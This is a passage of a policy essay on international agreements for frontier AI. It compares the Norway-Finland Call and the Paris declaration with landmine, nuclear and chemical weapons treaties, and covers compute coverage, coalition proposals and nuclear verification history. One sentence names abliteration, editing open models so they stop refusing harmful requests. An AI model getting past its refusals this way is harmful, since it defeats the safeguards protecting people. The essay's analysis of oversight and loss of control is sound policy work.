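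Some press accounts made the Call sound tougher than it is. In *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, Garekar (2026) wrote that it calls for "binding" government oversight, but the text does not use that word. A fact box in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, described the new institution as summoning states that cross agreed limits. Under the Call, states would meet when AI capabilities cross a threshold, whoever built the model. Stubb went a little further than his own text when he urged UN members to act so that the world would have such institutions, not merely to explore the idea (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026).

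Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may be why some reports counted 21 or 22 countries. Besides Finland, the countries included Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

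Canada, Ireland, Norway and South Africa had belonged to the core group on landmines. Austria and Mexico helped steer the treaties on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, but were not among the launch signatories.

Recruitment was informal. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how Støre texted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Carney has separately proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired and which coordinates financial regulators through legally non-binding standards.

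*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call a day after its launch. France's absence was conspicuous because President Emmanuel Macron was discussing AI regulation with Carney at about the same time, and it made the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The Call remains open to other leaders, and France, Britain and Japan later signed a declaration in Paris that cites it approvingly.

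Twenty countries are about a tenth of the UN's membership, well short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink give as a tipping point. The two governments whose companies build the strongest models were not among the twenty. When NRK asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call would change, he partly conceded that it might not change much. But he said governments had little choice except to use every diplomatic means they had, because a few companies in a few countries led the research.

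### Singapore's idea and the UN's new bodies

On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments must "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a treaty that sets general principles and creates institutions but leaves detailed duties for later. States adopted one for climate change in 1992, then negotiated limits on emissions in the Kyoto Protocol five years later.

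Balakrishnan only suggested that governments consider a convention, although the Straits Times headline calls this a proposal. Garekar's account of the speech mentions no draft or timetable. Balakrishnan wanted rules that would require rigorous testing before deployment, set clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and provide ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also thought the world might need an institution for AI comparable to the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, or the IAEA.

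Balakrishnan ruled out a halt to development, saying that superpower rivalry and the money at stake made it too late to ask for one. His idea therefore differs from the bans on mines and cluster munitions, and is probably easier for a government with large AI companies to consider. In his speech to the Assembly, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework.

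The UN has two new bodies for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both come from the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 after negotiations led by Sweden and Zambia. Participants in an AI summit in Paris reaffirmed the plan to create them in February 2025. Costa Rica and Spain then led the talks on the details, which the Assembly settled in a resolution that August. Costa Rica had also presided over the negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty.

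The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence without recommending policies, and the Dialogue gives governments, companies and researchers a place to discuss it. Neither can adopt rules, and the resolution bars both from addressing military matters. The panel can still influence the debate. On the day Norway and Finland published their Call, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling".

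Macron's government used France's seat on the Security Council to press its members to take up AI, and on 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed them. According to Aguirre, they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

### What the signatories promised in Paris

Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, also known as the Paris Declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments at the launch: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies and four research and civil society groups also signed. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral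 AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list and omits Sakana AI without explanation. In this version and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version leaves out verification, but this makes little practical difference because no version contains a procedure for verifying anything.

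The main commitments differ by signatory:

| Who | Promise | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | No date |
| Everyone | Publish test findings in a standard format and build a public repository | "Non-sensitive" findings only |
| Everyone | "Strict compliance" with safety standards | Standards are those that national authorities set or recognise |
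| Everyone | Share information about serious incidents | Will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Governments | Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Only "recognize the need" for laws to clarify liability for large-scale damage |
| Developers | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and support independent evaluation | Evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
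| Developers | Build mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Covers only operations "within their control" |

The shutdown promise is probably the most substantial. Norway and Finland had asked for testing before deployment, which would not cover a dangerous model that a company was still training or using only internally. Even with this promise, a developer cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Users can also edit such a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, a technique called abliteration. The developers only "acknowledge the risk" and the importance of addressing it.

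The promise of strict compliance depends on what each country requires. If a national authority has set no safety standard for frontier models, a company there has nothing to comply with, although it may still have to follow the rules where it sells its products, such as in the European Union. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The declaration also has no penalties.

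Google and Meta did not sign, and the published lists do not include xAI, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Google's absence matters most because it is one of the three companies with the strongest public models. Without Google and the Chinese developers, a common evaluation framework would leave out much of frontier AI, unless they joined later or governments required them to take part.

Government support was also narrow. Five of the six launch signatories had already signed the Norway-Finland Call, while Germany, Singapore and the European Commission had signed the Call but not the new declaration. After Britain and Japan joined, however, the United States, China and India were the only ones of September's six large absentees that had signed neither text.

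Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the country's coming G20 presidency. After the Paris meeting, his government hoped to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed to share methods for testing advanced models and to look for ways their diplomatic initiatives could support each other. The agreement, set out in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal obligations.

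### Washington and Beijing

President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but it signed neither the Call nor the Paris declaration.

A week after Trump's speech, he and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, criticises the document for leaving audits to the companies' boards and giving no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. The Paris text at least mentions national authorities and independent evaluators. But an American company can sign both and treat the weaker White House commitment as its government's policy.

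The United States signs international statements on AI when they place no limits on its companies. In February 2026, it and China were among 86 countries that endorsed a statement on "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI at a summit in New Delhi. *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (The Brussels Times) reports that the statement contained no binding commitments. In November, American officials signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the other signatories. All three had also signed the Norway-Finland Call. These three evidently saw no conflict between asking for controls on frontier models and helping the United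 States keep the technology from others.

The United States has also talked to China directly. After a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping in September, it announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control".

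The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Other governments therefore have no public text to join or to hold the two countries to.

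Bessent also took part in Macron's meeting on 9 November, but the United States did not sign the result. American officials seem willing to hear what the other governments want, even though Trump rejects any international body.

### The initiators and their companies

The strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Most of the states that began the diplomacy have nothing comparable:

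| State | What it started | Who trains general-purpose models there | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | The Call, with Finland | No major company; universities train Norwegian-language models | Very far |
| Finland | The Call, with Norway | Silo AI, owned by the American chipmaker AMD, has trained models for European languages | Very far |
| Singapore | The idea of a framework convention | No major company; a state-backed programme adapts models to Southeast Asian languages | Very far |
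| Costa Rica and Spain | Talks on the UN panel and Dialogue | None of note in Costa Rica; a public supercomputing centre in Spain | Very far |
| Canada | Carney's "technology stability" body | Cohere | Well behind |
| France | The Security Council meeting and the Paris declaration | Mistral AI | Behind the American and Chinese leaders |
| Britain | A planned agreement through the G20 | Google DeepMind, which is American-owned | At the frontier |

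France comes closest to having a leading AI company of its own. Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026), though a large model is not necessarily highly capable. Canada and France are small possessors of AI technology, much as Canada was of landmines, and both Cohere and Mistral signed the declaration in Paris alongside their governments. Britain's case is more awkward because its government signed but Google, which owns the frontier laboratory in London, did not.

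### How much of a broker's work is done

These states have contributed most by getting frontier AI onto the international agenda. Within one week in September, it came up in the General Assembly, the Security Council and a joint statement by leaders on five continents. But security incidents had already alarmed many governments, and the NRK report notes that the heads of several leading AI companies had recently called for slower development. It is therefore hard to tell how much attention the Call attracted by itself.

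States without leading AI companies have only begun to convene talks on frontier AI. Macron got company heads and an American cabinet member into the same discussion, which Norway could not have counted on doing. But while Canada set a deadline for a treaty on mines and Norway set one for a treaty on cluster munitions, neither the Call nor the Paris declaration sets one for a treaty on AI, and no core group of states has announced a standalone process.

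States have barely started drafting a treaty, and no government appears to have circulated a complete draft, as Austria did for landmines in 1996. A drafter would have to define which models the treaty covers, which capabilities count as a threshold, and what states must do when a model crosses it. The Norway-Finland Call raises the last two questions but does not answer them.

No outside party is known to be mediating between the United States and China. Unlike the American and Iranian governments in 1981, Trump and Xi are willing to meet, and they have discussed AI in person twice in three months. They may need a go-between only if those talks stall, or if they want other countries to accept what they have agreed. Singapore is a plausible candidate because it has signed both the Norway-Finland Call and the American-backed declaration in San Francisco. Balakrishnan has also said that shared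 rules must make sense in Beijing as well as New York.

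## Which earlier treaty would an agreement on frontier AI resemble?

Politically, an agreement on frontier AI would probably resemble the NPT more than the bans on mines, cluster munitions or nuclear weapons. A few holders control nearly all the technology and value it highly, and each would gain if its rivals accepted limits. But the NPT mainly restrained states without the bomb, whereas much of the worry about AI concerns what the leading companies will build next.

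| | NPT | Mine ban | Cluster munitions ban | TPNW | Possible AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives something up | Mostly states without the bomb | Members with mines | Members with cluster munitions | Nuclear-armed states, but none has joined | The United States, China and their companies, if it limits new models |
| Number of holders | Five in 1968 | More than 90 | Dozens | Nine | Two leading states and a handful of companies |
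| Value to holders | Very high | Modest for most | Moderate to high | Very high | Very high, for armies and the civilian economy |
| Visible harm | Two bombed cities; the danger of further spread was a forecast | Thousands of casualties a year | Duds in fields and villages | Survivors of bombings and tests | Some security incidents; the worst harms are forecasts |
| Checks on compliance | Inspections, but only compulsory for non-nuclear states | Annual reports and fact-finding missions | Annual reports; inspectors can count and weigh the banned features | Inspections of non-nuclear states; no method yet for warheads | Inspectors could count chips, but software is hard to check |
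| What holders gain | Fewer nuclear rivals | Reputation; safer land | Reputation; safer land | Reputation, with no promise that rivals will disarm | Limits on a rival; less risk of losing control of AI |

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the United States and China have different reasons to resist limits. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it sees no reason to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would show outsiders its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its training methods. The paper came out in March, before Trump and Xi began discussing joint guardrails, and it may underrate their willingness to talk, though neither has yet accepted a public limit.

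Counting chips would also become a weaker check over time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that one open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. If developers keep finding such savings, a rule that applies only to very large models will miss a growing number of capable ones.

### How much would a treaty cover?

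A treaty's coverage is the share of the restricted activity that its members control. For a ban, it makes sense to count what members held when they joined, since a successful ban leaves nothing to count afterward.

Members of the mine ban treaty have destroyed over 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Nobody has a precise total for non-members' stocks. A UN report of June 2026 estimated only that states still hold "millions", according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026). Earlier editions of Landmine Monitor put non-members' stocks at less than 50 million. If non-members have 50 million, members held 55 million out of 105 million, or 52 per cent. Using the 1999 estimate of about 160 million for non-members, the members' share would be only about a quarter.

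Warhead counts are a better measure of a treaty's coverage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2026) estimates that Russia has 5,420, the United States 5,042, China 620, France 370 and Britain 225, out of a world total of 12,187. No member of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) has any, so the treaty covers none of these warheads.

Computing power is the nearest thing AI has to a stockpile, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from an American research institute, finds that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A treaty joined by every other country would cover the remaining 18 per cent, roughly.

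| Treaty | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Mine ban | 55 million of 105 million mines | About 52%, very uncertain |
| NPT | 11,677 of 12,187 warheads | 96% |
| TPNW | 0 of 12,187 warheads | 0% |
| Nuclear treaty without the United States and China | 6,525 of 12,187 warheads | 54% |
| AI treaty without the United States and China | 100 − 72 − 10 | 18% |
| AI treaty with China but not the United States | 100 − 72 | 28% |
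| AI treaty with the United States but not China | 100 − 10 | 90% |

Having the main owners of a weapon in a treaty does not guarantee restraint. The NPT includes the owners of 96 per cent of all nuclear warheads but sets no limit on how many they keep. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) found that all nine nuclear-armed states strengthened their arsenals in 2025.

Low coverage is a more serious problem, and 18 per cent is probably too generous. That figure is based on where chips are located, but Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and some of their chips are outside the United States. If the treaty restricted only the training of frontier models, its coverage would fall further. In a chart that the writer Dror Poleg made from Epoch AI's database of notable models, the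 United States and China account for nearly all frontier training compute. By that measure, a treaty without those two countries would cover almost no frontier training, much as the TPNW covers no nuclear weapons.

Smuggling makes China's share hard to estimate. Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the smuggled chips would raise China's share to about 9 per cent. This hardly changes the result, which depends mostly on the United States.

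These shares could also change quickly. Stanford HAI reports that world AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, about 70 per cent of the computing power in use a year from now will come from chips not yet installed. Control over new chips would then soon matter more than control over existing ones, whereas the main task with mines was destroying old stocks.

### An idea that the rivals adopt

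Ireland proposed the NPT's basic bargain in 1958, and the superpowers began serious drafting in 1965, when they had their own reasons to want a treaty. A broker could play a similar role for AI by preparing definitions, capability thresholds and rules for reporting incidents that the United States and China could adopt later. Only those two governments would need to agree at first, and each might accept limits if they also bound the other. A treaty that included both would cover at least 82 per cent of AI computing power.

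*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out one possible agreement. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops dangerous advances but keeps existing uses of AI. They would be the first members of an executive council, and each would gather its own evidence that the other is complying. States with particular leverage over AI might join them later, but the draft keeps the number of parties small so that the council can respond quickly.

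A country that helped write such an agreement might therefore have no say in how it worked. Ireland accepted a similar position in the 1960s, when it left the details of the NPT to the nuclear powers.

The main objection is that rivals adopt only the parts of a proposal that suit them. The superpowers kept Ireland's rule against transferring nuclear weapons, but promised only to negotiate about their own. An AI treaty like this could keep frontier models out of other countries' hands while American and Chinese companies went on building stronger ones. This might make misuse less likely, but it would not stop a leading laboratory from losing control of its own system. MIRI's draft would make the leaders stop too, which is far more than the NPT required of the nuclear powers.

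Brokers also have to be acceptable to both sides. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs both the United States and China on board. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, from the NUS Asia Research Institute, argues that old alliances and mistrust of Beijing push Western countries to align with Silicon Valley first. It recommends academic exchanges and non-governmental organisations as channels to both powers. These channels would be slower than talks between ministers, but a government could use them without appearing to change sides.

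### A ban without the holders

States without frontier laboratories could also ban some kinds of AI among themselves and rely on stigma to influence everyone else. They would need nobody's permission and could start as soon as enough governments were willing.

Stigma might work better on companies than it has on armies. An AI company needs customers, investors and skilled staff, many of them in countries that might join a ban, and it can lose them to competitors. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so campaigners would have few targets. The TPNW offers a little support for this, since fewer financial institutions now invest in companies that make nuclear weapons, although those companies do not seem short of money.

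According to Landmine Monitor, more than a dozen states joined the mine ban after first voting for the General Assembly's annual resolution in support of it, so a vote can be a step towards membership. But a state can also vote for the resolution without giving anything up. Myanmar has voted for it since 2022 while its army has laid more mines, and Singapore votes for it but has said that a blanket ban on mines may be counterproductive.

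A ban on frontier AI would start under worse conditions than the mine ban did. At first, it would reach almost none of the activity it was meant to restrict. Campaigners could point to few identifiable victims, and would mostly have to describe harms that have not happened yet to people who may find the same models useful at work.

It would be hard to make AI in general shameful, so a narrower target might help. It would be easier to condemn a company for releasing an untested model or building one that nobody can shut down. Condemning only these practices would leave most commercial uses alone, and some developers have already promised to avoid both. Even so, public criticism would probably put more pressure on American companies than on Chinese ones.

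### A coalition that restricts trade

Countries that cannot persuade the states with frontier AI to join an agreement could try to put them at a disadvantage for staying out. Under one published proposal, "middle powers", meaning countries with some economic weight but no chance of winning an AI race, would do this together to push the United States and China into a separate agreement with inspections, such as the one MIRI proposed.

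The coalition would begin work once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and would restrict imports of AI services from them. If a non-member crossed an agreed red line in AI research, all members would raise the penalties together, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, embargoes and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. The proposal assumes that each new member would make staying out more damaging for other countries, until one superpower joined and left the other isolated.

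Its best argument is that the United States and China both depend on foreign suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Because most future computing power will come from new chips, losing access to these suppliers would soon hurt either country. MIRI likewise argues that an agreement to halt superintelligence can work without every country joining if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. But MIRI's draft agreement includes the United States, while a coalition of middle powers would not.

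The population threshold is hard to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan and Canada together have roughly a quarter of the world's GDP but only about 8 per cent of its people. To reach it, they would need India, or most of the other very large developing countries, to join. Wilkinson and colleagues report that many countries in the Global South care more about getting AI infrastructure than about regulating it, so they may not want to cut themselves off from the main suppliers.

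The main objection to the proposal is that the United States might retaliate. Many likely members, including Taiwan, depend on it for their defence, and Washington could give each one a reason to leave. Supporters have suggested heavy penalties for members that defect, but a government that feared losing American protection might accept them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises these countries to build enough capacity and bargaining power to avoid subordination, but not to break off valuable partnerships. That advice is much more cautious than the proposal, and probably closer to what most of their governments would consider.

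The pressure would also fall unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply, so the same measures could slow China much more and widen the American lead. Beijing would then have little reason to see the coalition as neutral.

Enforcement would be difficult even with willing members. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI interprets the gap as a sign of large-scale smuggling around American controls. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, warns that using export controls to coerce other countries weakens the legitimacy of export controls generally. The proposal cites the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents for its trade measures, but the most powerful states belonged to both treaties and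 helped to enforce them.

The self-defence clause is the riskiest part. The UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs, and few governments would accept that training a model counts as one. Threatening force against two nuclear powers could also cause the kind of disaster the coalition wants to prevent.

### Does a crisis have to come first?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles will overcome these obstacles. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when an AI crisis makes inaction too damaging, for example if AI failures freeze financial markets or a developer loses control of a system. Governments find it harder to delay or veto a common response during a crisis.

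The paper's examples come mostly from outside arms control. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to international safety norms, and within five months states adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which attackers used malicious software to lock computers around the world and demand payment, governments strengthened their national cybersecurity agencies. By contrast, the paper treats the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

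The weapons treaties partly support this argument. China's first nuclear test in 1964 helped advance the NPT, and the 2006 war in Lebanon did the same for the cluster munitions ban. The mine ban, however, followed years of steady casualties rather than a single disaster. The AI security incidents of summer 2026 led to declarations but no treaty, either because the incidents were too small or because no government had a draft treaty ready.

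The paper recommends preparing treaty frameworks in separate modules, with agreed red lines, that governments could adopt quickly after a shock. Drafters could leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who pays, for later. It also recommends that governments give their AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis, set up direct lines between rival capitals and prepare technical tools such as procedures for shutting models down. A government without a frontier laboratory could do much of the drafting and diplomacy. Austria showed how useful this can be when it sent out a complete draft of the mine ban treaty within weeks of Canada's invitation.

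Waiting for a crisis is dangerous, and Wilkinson and colleagues do not say that one is desirable. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The first disaster large enough to change minds might also be too large to recover from. A smaller one could make things worse if Washington and Beijing blamed each other for it. The examples also come from crises known for the rules that followed, so it is hard to tell how often a crisis produces any agreement.

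### A technology with many uses

Mines and cluster munitions have no civilian use, so banning them took little away from anyone except the armed forces and the companies that made them. Frontier AI models write software, help doctors and do scientific research, and the brokers want these benefits too. Norway could give up its cluster munitions without making its economy less productive, but Wilkinson and colleagues describe middle powers as betting their growth strategies on AI. None of the precedents in the table involved giving up a technology that states were counting on for economic growth.

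An agreement on frontier AI would most resemble the NPT, which let countries build nuclear power stations if they promised not to build bombs. Inspectors could separate the two uses fairly well by tracking uranium and plutonium. AI chips use up no comparable material for inspectors to track, and the same model can both fix a security flaw and exploit it. Offering access to the technology in return for restraint, as the NPT did, might still attract developing countries, but it would also spread the skills and equipment that the agreement was meant to control, as happened with nuclear technology under the NPT.

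An agreement on frontier AI could restrict a few dangerous activities and leave the rest alone, as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does for chemistry, another technology with great civilian value. The convention bans chemical weapons but permits a very large chemical industry, with inspections of civilian plants. In this respect it is a better model than any of the four existing treaties in the table.

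A laboratory could build a dangerous AI model while trying to build a useful one, whereas nerve gas programmes are deliberate. A ban on harmful purposes would miss that case, so an agreement would also have to regulate how companies train, test and secure their models. International rules on aviation and nuclear power similarly set safety standards for civilian industries. The Norway-Finland Call, with its requests for testing before deployment and reports of serious incidents, is closer to those rules than to a weapons ban.

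## Does a state need its own AI laboratory to broker an agreement?

International safety rules for frontier AI would have to cover how companies train, test and secure their models, and most of the experts in these practices work for those companies. A government with a frontier laboratory at home might therefore seem a better broker. It could learn from the laboratory's staff, offer its rivals something they want in negotiations, restrain its own company before asking others to do the same, and get the rest of the industry to listen.

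If a broker needs its own AI laboratory, hardly any state qualifies. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues that every country except the United States and China is short of the capital, energy, chips and talent needed to build frontier models. The most ambitious projects elsewhere are planned only to match the computing capacity that the United States had a year earlier. Brookings agrees that no middle power acting alone can match either country.

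### How states without the bomb learned to check on it

Nuclear weapons are the best test of whether a state must own a technology to understand it, because governments without warheads spent decades working out how to monitor those that had them.

Sweden did much of this work, but it already had expertise in nuclear weapons. It planned for years to build a bomb, and by 1968 it could have produced nuclear weapons within a few years, according to Jonter's *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010). It gave up the programme when it joined the NPT that year. Jonter attributes this partly to public opposition, American pressure and the growing norm against new nuclear powers. By 1969 Sweden's "weapons experts had become disarmament experts", according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009).

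Swedish diplomats and scientists concentrated on underground nuclear tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover these, because nobody could yet verify a ban on them. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and distant instruments could not always distinguish the two. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union would not admit them. In 1966 Sweden invited scientists from Japan, India, Australia, Canada and possibly Italy, none of which had nuclear weapons, to compare detection methods, NZPA-Reuter's *Swedish Disarmament Bid* reported.

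The record of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976) shows that Sweden formally proposed a group of experts on monitoring a test ban. The conference, the forerunner of the Conference on Disarmament, created the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. Over the group's 20 years, two Swedes chaired it in turn and a Norwegian, Frode Ringdal, was its only scientific secretary, although Norway was just an observer at the conference.

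By 1978 the group had designed a system of more than 50 seismic stations, a network for exchanging their data, and international centres to analyse it. The experts could test the design without nuclear explosions because earthquakes gave them plenty of signals to locate. In the first global trial, in 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries sent data to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Sixty countries took part in the third, which began in 1995. In *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, Dahlman (2013) writes that the 1978 design became the basis of the test ban's monitoring system. Dahlman was the group's second chair, so he has reason to favour its work, but the monitoring system has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

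Norway contributed a great deal to the monitoring of nuclear tests without having a weapons programme. According to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna's *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, the US Advanced Research Projects Agency paid from 1968 for a large seismic array in southeastern Norway, where the geology was good for recording Soviet tests. An array combines the signals of many instruments, so that real tremors add up while background noise mostly cancels out. This one had 22 clusters of instruments spread over about 110 kilometres.

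In 1976 the agency cut its support, and the array shrank to seven clusters. The Norwegian scientists and their American colleagues then developed a much smaller design. In early trials, six instruments in an area about two kilometres across could locate earthquakes and explosions in the region automatically. Half of the locations were within 30 kilometres of those from the entire Nordic network, which had an error of 10 to 30 kilometres or more. The finished array opened in 1985 with 25 instruments and became a model for stations in other countries.

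Norway's knowledge therefore depended on money from a nuclear power, and Washington could withdraw it when its priorities changed. But the agreement allowed Norway to share the data openly, and Norwegian scientists kept their skills when the funding fell. Sweden later developed a device that detects the radioactive gases released by underground tests. CTBTO's *Executive Secretary meets Swedish Foreign Minister* calls the device one of the key technologies for monitoring the ban.

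Because of this knowledge, negotiators had a tested system to write into the treaty when the politics changed. But the knowledge did not produce a treaty by itself. The group had its basic design 16 years before governments began negotiating the test ban in 1994, and the treaty has still not entered into force.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Confirming that a state has dismantled a warhead is harder than detecting a nuclear test, because the evidence is inside a weapon whose design is secret. Britain and Norway began to study the problem together in 2007, the first time a nuclear-armed state had tried such research with a state that had no nuclear weapons.

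In June 2009 Britain and Norway staged the dismantling of an imaginary bomb in Norway. They swapped roles to avoid revealing real secrets, so Norwegians guarded the bomb and British specialists inspected it. A piece of radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors marked their seals with random flecks of glitter and compared photographs to check that nobody had replaced one. A jointly designed detector measured the radiation from each closed container but showed only a green or red light, so it could confirm that the declared material was there without revealing anything else.

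The detector worked all four times, and the inspectors were highly confident that the same object had passed through the whole process. But they could not confirm that it was the declared weapon and not a decoy. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) calls this the "initialization problem" and concludes that it is unclear what states without nuclear weapons could do about it. The inspectors came from a nuclear-armed state, and its experience with real weapons had not given them an answer either, though the exercise was not designed to find one.

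The two countries held another exercise in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, with Norwegians as the inspectors. The hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. They would not supply building plans or explain how the containers worked. The Norwegians could not tell how someone might smuggle material out or whether their seals would hold, and they left with "an incomplete overview of the facility", according to the two countries' 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*.

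The two countries made more progress on the detector. In 2012 they tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. It compares the amounts of two kinds of plutonium and indicates only whether the ratio is above an agreed threshold, because the exact mixture in a warhead may be secret. By 2015 it worked in a laboratory, but the researchers were still figuring out how to interpret its results for an unknown object at an operational site.

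In these exercises, Norway could help design instruments and procedures without having a bomb of its own. It lacked access more than expertise. Access was also the larger constraint with the M85 bomblet, which Norway owned but understood properly only after its experts had reached the strike sites in Lebanon.

### What outside testers can learn about an AI model

AI models are easier to study than warheads in one respect, because a tester with access can run a model thousands of times and read much of what it writes while it works. But AI companies release new models every few months, while the physics of the explosions that seismologists studied barely changed in 20 years.

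Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models but does not train them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar organisations.

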